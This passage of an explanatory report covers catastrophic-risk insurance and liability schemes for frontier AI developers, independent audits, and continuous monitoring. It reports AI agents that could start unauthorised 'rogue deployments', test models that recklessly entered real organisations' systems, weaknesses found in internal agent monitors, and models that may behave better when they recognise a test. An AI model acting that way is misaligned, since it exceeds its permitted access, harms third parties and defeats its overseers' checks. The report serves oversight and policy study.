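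The mandate's main weakness is how little cover it requires. For the developer in the opening example, $2 billion of cover adds only $2 million to the expected payment for a $1 trillion catastrophe. The case for the mandate therefore depends on what the insurer would inspect and require, and on Trout's assumption that precautions against a $2 billion disaster also make a much larger one less likely. Weil's near-miss damages depend on almost the same assumption.

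### Setting a price without a record

Critics of compulsory insurance object that nobody has the data to price an AI catastrophe. Trout looked at how insurers had handled other rare disasters.

Life insurers had included pandemics in their models for years and came through COVID-19 fairly well. Business interruption insurers suffered heavy losses because they had not foreseen long lockdowns. Many believed their policies excluded pandemics, but courts ruled against them.

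Before 11 September 2001, American insurers usually covered terrorism in standard commercial policies at no extra charge. After the attacks cost them $32.5 billion, insurers excluded terrorism or raised prices steeply. The premium per dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold. According to Trout and colleagues, the loss of cover grounded aircraft and stopped large construction projects, because lenders required insurance. Specialists now model terrorism risk, and underwriters told Trout that the models are very uncertain but better than nothing.

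Trout concludes that insurers price a danger reasonably well once they have recognised it, even with little data, but fail badly when they have not thought of it. The pandemic evidence is weaker than it looks, because life insurers had records of past epidemics. Terrorism is a closer comparison with AI, because the attackers adapt and the record is short. It supports only the claim that insurers will offer some cover after a disaster has forced them to consider the risk and, in the United States, after the government has agreed to share the losses.

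Trout's nuclear example is more encouraging. A 1981 study worked backwards from premiums and found that insurers were assuming one serious reactor accident every 400 reactor-years, 50 times the rate in the government's WASH-1400 study. Trout cites a 1992 study of accident data which found that the insurers' figure was more accurate. Insurers tend to charge extra for uncertainty, so their premiums were not pure forecasts, but erring high protected them better than the official estimate would have.

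For AI, this favours a mandate that specifies which catastrophes insurance must cover and requires the insurer to keep looking for new ones. But this does not show that an insurer could tell a careful developer from a careless one. Trout concedes that premiums might depend on crude measures such as the size of a company's operations. Such premiums could still discourage a developer from expanding too fast, but they would not reward better safeguards, so the insurer would have to require those as a condition of cover.

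### A Price-Anderson Act for AI

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes adapting the American nuclear liability scheme. Developers of frontier models would be strictly liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. Victims could sue only the developer, not the businesses using its model, so insurers could concentrate their money on one policy. The developer would have to carry insurance, and the law would cap its liability.

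Weil objects most strongly to the cap. He argues that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe but nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe, so developers should bear the risk of the worst outcomes. A cap removes part of their incentive to reduce that risk. If liability is capped at $200 billion, a safeguard that would reduce the harm from $1 trillion to $300 billion saves the developer nothing in damages.

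Trout replies that bankruptcy already caps liability at what a developer owns, so a much higher legal cap, backed by compulsory insurance, would be an improvement. He doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers any more careful. His reply answers the objection for the $50 billion developer, which could otherwise pay only a quarter of that sum, but not for a company with more than $200 billion in assets, because the cap would protect some of what victims could otherwise claim.

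A high cap also helps only if there is enough money to pay claims up to it. Commercial insurers could supply perhaps a tenth of $200 billion, and the rest would have to come from the industry or the state. Benjamin Gil Friedman's proposal for "shared residual liability" (summarised in Oxford Law Blogs, 2025) would make frontier developers jointly liable for catastrophic damages that one of them can't pay. Like the mutual, this would encourage them to police one another, but a reckless developer's mistake could also bankrupt a careful rival.

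### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers already pass some hurricane and earthquake risk to investors through catastrophe bonds. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) suggests that AI developers do the same. Investors would put money into a separate legal entity, which would hold it in safe assets, and the developer would pay them interest every year. If a specified AI disaster happened, the money would go towards paying for the damage and the investors would lose it.

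Reti and Weil assume an expected loss of 2% a year and add four to six times that amount to attract investors to an unfamiliar risk:

2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14% a year

If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds could provide about $350–500 million of cover. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to $3–5 billion within years. Each developer's rate would also depend on an independent index of its safety practices, so careful companies would pay less.

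The bond needs a trigger, a rule that determines when investors lose their money. A court judgment would be accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised access to a certain amount of resources, would be faster but may not match the damage. Leung and colleagues say this mismatch is why such bonds did not yet exist in May 2026, since a provider's outage or its withdrawal of a model may have little to do with what victims lose. Investors might also lose their money just as AI shares collapsed, which would put off those who own technology stocks.

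Reti and Weil suggest that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, the risk might be higher than developers assume. But a confusing payout trigger could deter buyers just as easily. Trout and colleagues point out that investors know far less than developers do, so someone would still have to audit the companies first. Reti heads a startup that quantifies AI risk, according to his AI Frontiers profile, and that business would gain from such a market.

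### The state as insurer of last resort

Governments tend to pay for disasters whether or not they have promised to, because they can't credibly refuse to help victims or rescue a vital industry. Trout's paper on uninsurable risks proposes that the state charge developers for this protection in advance. Anyone training a model above a certain size would pay a fee for each training run, based on the estimated chance and cost of a disaster.

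The government would estimate the chance by surveying experts, including the developers, using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. If 40% say the risk is above 0.1%, but the group had predicted that only 20% would, those who gave that answer earn a larger payment because it was more common than predicted. People tend to think their own view is more common than others think it is, so under the method's assumptions an expert does best by answering honestly, provided most of the others do too. A developer's answer would not count towards its own fee.

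Some of the money would then support safety research through a matching formula that favours research several companies find useful. A project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If four developers give $1 million each, the project receives (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)² = $16 million, of which the state adds $12 million. The state adds nothing if one developer gives the $4 million alone.

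Of these proposals, only the fee could charge for the whole risk before an accident happens. The table applies each proposal to the developer in the opening example. For near-miss damages, it assumes a one-in-ten chance of a near miss and an award of $1 billion.

| Arrangement | Expected payment, out of $1 billion |
|---|---|
| The developer's own assets | $50 million |
| Plus a $500 million catastrophe bond | $50.5 million |
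| Plus $2 billion of compulsory insurance | $52 million |
| Plus near-miss damages | $150 million |
| Liability capped at $200 billion, fully funded | $200 million |
| Joint liability of five such developers | $250 million |
| Risk-based fee | $1 billion |

The last row is only as reliable as the probability estimate behind it. If experts put the chance of catastrophe between 0.01% and 1%, the fee could be anywhere from $100 million to $10 billion. The survey method rewards experts for answering honestly, but it can't make up for what no expert knows, and Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

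A state that offers protection without charging for the risk may encourage carelessness. Trout and colleagues describe the US terrorism programme as a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard. No arrangement can compensate anyone after human extinction, so a fee for that risk is really a tax. Its value is that it encourages precautions and funds research.

### Proving what caused the harm

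Except for the fee, these schemes mostly require someone to link the harm to a particular developer. Weil expects this to be easier than with climate change, because AI harms will often be traceable to one system. Under strict liability, the victim would not have to prove carelessness but would still have to prove that the system caused the harm.

Righetti's central estimates imply that a model without safeguards would be responsible for about six in seven attempts to start an epidemic. A court would still need evidence about the actual attacker, who may have used several companies' models or a downloaded copy that kept no records. Weil excludes some harms from his scheme. He sees no plausible way to hold a company liable if it publishes a model, rivals rush to catch up, and one of them releases something dangerous. He would leave such cases to direct regulation.

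### What legislatures have done

Lawmakers have been more willing to require information about catastrophic risk than to decide who pays for it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025 with Anthropic's support, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. It does not require insurance, and it caps fines at $1 million per violation, a thousandth of the expected harm in the opening example. New York followed in December 2025 with the RAISE Act, which also covers safety plans and incident reports.

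Two bills introduced in the US Senate in 2025 took opposite approaches to AI developers' liability. Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, proposed the RISE Act in June. It would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors or lawyers use their systems, if the developers publish certain technical information. In September Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products and let people sue over defective designs. Neither bill would require developers to insure against a catastrophe.

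The European Commission decided in 2025 to withdraw a proposed directive on AI liability that would have made fault and causation easier to prove. A 2024 directive extends strict product liability to software and gives member states until 9 December 2026 to adopt it. In technically complex cases, it allows courts to presume that a defect caused the harm. That will help an injured person sue a developer, but it doesn't ensure that the developer can pay.

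A state guarantee seems further off. Leung and colleagues think it would have the most money behind it of any option, but the weakest political prospects, because no AI disaster has yet forced governments and insurers to agree on one. The United States created its terrorism insurance programme only after the attacks of 2001, when insurers had withdrawn cover.

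## Independent audits of frontier AI companies

Frontier AI developers hold most of the evidence about how dangerous their systems are. An outsider who tests a public chatbot can't examine the models that only employees use, the company's defences against theft, or the warnings its managers overruled.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes giving independent experts secure access to AI companies' private information so they can check each company's safety claims and compare its practices with set standards. Several of its contributors work for organisations that assess or insure AI systems, which would gain from more auditing.

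### What an auditor would examine

The proposal covers deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft or tampering, and harms that develop as people use AI, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. Auditors would examine the whole company, because an accurate finding about one product can mislead readers about the total risk. A public chatbot may be well controlled while employees use a more capable model with fewer restrictions. Engineers may add a tool or relax a filter after the audit. A thief who copies the model can use it without the public service's safeguards.

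Auditors would study the company's models, its computing hardware and how its managers make decisions. The hardware matters because training a large model takes a lot of computing power. If a company can't account for all the computing power it used, it may have trained a model the auditor doesn't know about.

The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The higher the level, the less the auditor takes on trust.

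| Level | Length | Typical access | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, its written reasoning, some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Part of the model's internal workings, full safety cases, incident records, staff interviews | Problems outside the sampled areas, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
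| AAL-3, high | Several years | Every model, the training data, any process or decision | Tampering with hardware or with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware inspections, unannounced visits | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

For example, an auditor might check a company's claim that it follows its own release procedure. At AAL-1, the auditor reads the procedure and largely accepts the company's word. At AAL-2, the auditor also checks the records of a particular release and interviews the people involved. At AAL-3, the auditor watches the company make release decisions.

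*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends AAL-1 for every frontier developer and AAL-2 soon for the leading ones. According to the paper, AAL-3 was very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible in January 2026, but both might become possible during 2027 if investment began quickly.

### Who may audit

Auditors could be companies, nonprofits or groups of specialists working under a lead auditor, who would be responsible for the result. The lead auditor could not own shares in the AI company being audited. People moving between the AI company and the auditor would have to wait before working on that company's audits, and auditors would have to keep consulting separate from auditing. Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron before its collapse, earned about $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for consulting.

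Other professions often limit the share of an auditor's income that may come from one client to 10% or 15%. This limit would be hard to apply in frontier AI because there are so few developers. An auditor with six clients paying equal fees and no other business would get about 17% of its income from each.

Payment could never depend on the findings, but an auditor would still have a reason to please its client, as the notified bodies for medical devices do. At AAL-3, the money would therefore have to come from someone other than the audited company. It could come from insurers, a fund run by a regulator or a levy on the industry. The proposal doesn't specify which because there is little evidence on which works best. A public-interest body would also inspect the auditors and withdraw their accreditation if necessary.

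### What reviewers have done so far

In October 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, reviewed Anthropic's assessment of its models' potential for sabotage. It read unredacted drafts and obtained further private evidence in writing and in conversation. *Frontier AI Auditing* counts this review as one of the first audits at AAL-1.

METR had access to much more information for some of its 2026 reviews than for others. Anthropic shared an unredacted report on Claude Opus 4.6 for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026). Anthropic also supplied a draft internal review and answered more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. By contrast, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the company's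 internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted that review but did neither.

The broadest exercise was a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and to private information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them hard to shut down.

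The companies could not veto that report, but each could redact its own private information or leave the pilot unannounced. METR acknowledges that its need for good working relationships affected the design of the pilot and how hard it resisted redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, but readers can't tell how a reviewer with a legal right of access would have used the same evidence.

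The longest review examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, studied internal data and held about 15 interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. The review's length and access resemble those of an AAL-2 audit, but it covered only one question.

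Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was consistent with that figure but did not show how close it was to the limit, which private access revealed.

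Readers can't check the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other AI developers move faster. METR could disclose the redactions and describe the missing evidence in general terms.

Anthropic did not pay METR for this work but gave it free use of its models. METR has other income and raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, according to its *Updates*. It therefore depends on AI companies more for access than for money, and changing its funding would not remove its dependence on them for access.

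The reviews have affected Anthropic's documents more visibly than its decisions. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. The company had relied on a small internal survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion on other grounds and expected Anthropic to revise the public report. In November, nearly four months after Anthropic's July models, METR accepted in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from those models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the early-warning threshold.

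*Frontier AI Auditing* reports that the British and American governments' testing institutes found safety problems that developers then fixed before launch. METR has also looked for weaknesses in the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic and OpenAI. It found several new ones in each three-week exercise.

### Duties to publish and duties to be checked

American law in late 2026 mostly requires frontier developers to publish information, but not to let outsiders check it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), already in force, requires large developers to publish a safety plan and a report on each new frontier model. The report must describe how far outside evaluators were involved, but the developer may lawfully report that there were none. The developer must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours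 if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties to publish and requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours. Neither law requires an independent audit. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that would have required one every year, but the governor vetoed it.

A duty to publish has some force without an audit, because California can fine a developer for a false statement about catastrophic risk. But officials first have to discover that the statement is false. They may learn this from employees, because SB 53 protects those who report serious dangers.

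The EU's Code of Practice comes closer to requiring outside checks. Developers that sign it must have independent evaluators assess the models that pose the most serious risks, including after release. They can skip this if a model is sufficiently similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search and find no qualified evaluator. The second exception could matter, since *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that dedicated organisations employ only a few hundred people to assess frontier AI safety. Neither Meta nor the Chinese developers had signed the voluntary code by January 2026. The required evaluations also cover only models, so they are narrower than an audit of the whole company.

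Another approach, proposed in bills such as California's SB 813, is to license private verifiers. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have the attorney general license private organisations to certify AI developers, and would give certified developers some protection in lawsuits over injury or property damage. That protection would give developers a reason to seek certification even if no law required it, but also a reason to look for the most lenient verifier. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that a broad legal shield in return for shallow audits would leave almost everyone worse off. Some supporters of private verification would have the government set the maximum risk and let verifiers work out how companies should stay within that limit. This would restrict how far verifiers could compete by being lenient, provided someone could measure the risk.

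### Watching a system after release

Even a thorough audit soon becomes outdated if the system keeps changing. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* therefore treats auditing as continuous measurement. The auditor sets a limit, such as a failure rate of 1%, and judges from real-world usage data whether the system is exceeding it.

Repeated checks make a false alarm more likely, just as repeated attempts make a substandard device more likely to pass a test. If an auditor tests fresh data every week, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 93%.

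The paper points to methods that remain valid however often the auditor looks. One simple version uses a running score. Suppose the auditor of an online shop's refund agent checks a random sample of its decisions and wants to know if the error rate has risen from 1% to about 2%. The score starts at 1 and changes after each decision:

after an error: multiply by 0.02 ÷ 0.01 = 2

after a correct decision: multiply by 0.98 ÷ 0.99 ≈ 0.99

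If the true error rate is 1%, the average multiplier is exactly 1:

0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × (0.98 ÷ 0.99) = 0.02 + 0.98 = 1

The score then does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore check the score after every decision and raise an alarm at 20, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole period.

In this invented example, the auditor checks 200 decisions a week.

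| Week | Errors found | Score at the end of the week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 4 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 5 | 22.9 |

The alarm goes off in the fourth week, after 16 errors in 800 decisions. On average, it takes about 800 decisions to go off if the true error rate is 2%, and about 130 if the rate is 5%.

A long run of good performance shrinks the score, which can delay the alarm. After 2,000 decisions with an error rate of 0.5%, the score would typically be around two millionths. If the rate then rose to 2%, the auditor would need about 4,000 more decisions to notice. Starting a new score with each software release avoids much of this delay, but each new score has its own 5% chance of a false alarm.

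The method also depends on the auditor recognising errors, and it is slow for rare failures. Detecting a rise from one to two failures per million decisions would require checking more than 8 million decisions, so the method is of little use against the catastrophes that worry frontier developers most.

### Tests that reached real systems

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered other organisations' live systems during cybersecurity tests. According to TechFeed, the company had searched the records of 141,006 test runs and found six that reached three organisations. In September, The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* described a much larger search that brought the total to four incidents, with the fourth becoming public about six weeks after the first three.

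Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had left one open. The models also ran without the company's usual filters and monitoring for cyber misuse. Anthropic found the incidents later by searching its records.

An auditor who read 1,000 of the 141,006 runs at random would have had about a 96% chance of missing all six. Checking the assumption behind the tests would have been much easier, because an engineer could have tried to reach the internet from inside the test environment before any model ran there.

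The same outside partner had built all the tests involved. TechFeed identifies it as Irregular, which *Frontier AI Auditing* lists among the few specialised private evaluators. The Next Web had already linked breaches at three AI companies to one vendor. An evaluator that works for several developers can spread good methods between them, but its mistakes can also become a common-cause failure. Anthropic now requires such partners to meet conditions before running unreleased models without safeguards.

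Anthropic also corrected its explanation. In July it relied on the models' written reasoning for its claims about what they had believed about their surroundings. According to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, the company later accepted that this was not enough evidence for such strong claims. It reran parts of the transcripts, examined the models' internal activity and concluded that they had been reckless, tending to keep pursuing a task even when doing so could cause harm. This matters for AAL-1 audits, where a model's written reasoning is one of the main things an auditor can see.

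Anthropic then asked METR to investigate the incidents independently. California's reporting duty might not have exposed them. Its definition of a critical safety incident centres on death, injury, catastrophic harm and models that deceive their developer, so a break-in that injured nobody may fall outside it.

### Secrets, standards and false comfort

Companies still decide who reviews them. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the company's directors, can request an outside review of the company's risk report, but had not done so by August 2026, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Using that power would at least take the choice of auditor away from the managers whose work the auditor examines. But an independently chosen auditor achieves little if the scope of the audit is narrow, as the PIP breast implants showed. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore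 recommends that auditors be free to widen an investigation and to draw unfavourable conclusions when a company withholds access without a good reason.

Auditors also have no agreed standard to apply, and the choice of standard can change the verdict. American courts, for example, used a program called COMPAS to predict whether defendants would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that it wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk more often than white defendants. The program's developer replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending in both groups. Both had analysed the results correctly but used different definitions of fairness. An auditor who chose the definition after seeing the results could have called the program fair or unfair.

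Auditors can reduce this problem by publishing their criteria before they see the results. They can also check a company against its own safety policy, as they often do now, but then a company that promises little can easily pass. Common minimum standards would remove that advantage, but someone with enough authority would have to set them.

Developers worry that auditors will leak their secrets. METR reported two security incidents in August 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's public systems, but METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Companies can reduce this risk by having auditors work on the company's premises or on computers that prevent copying. Buyers already work this way when they inspect a rival before a merger. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a system that protects both the model and the auditor's tests, but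 only on small models that were not in commercial use.

These precautions protect the secrets, but the public still can't judge the evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators, and having an arbitrator settle disputes over what the public may read. That would be better than letting the company make every redaction, as long as the regulator has staff who can understand the full report.

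A favourable audit may also make people too confident. Investors often assume that a financial audit rules out fraud, although auditors promise much less. Stating the assurance level would help specialists, but many customers will hear only that a company passed. A certificate would be harder to misuse if it listed what the auditor did not examine and lapsed when the system changed.

A model may also recognise a test and behave better than usual, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did when they detected an emissions test. Auditors can keep their questions secret, examine the model's internal activity and monitor it in real use. The incidents at Anthropic show the opposite danger, that a model treats a real system as part of a test. An auditor could check for this by placing the model in an isolated copy of a real system, giving it growing evidence that the system is real, and recording whether it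 stops.
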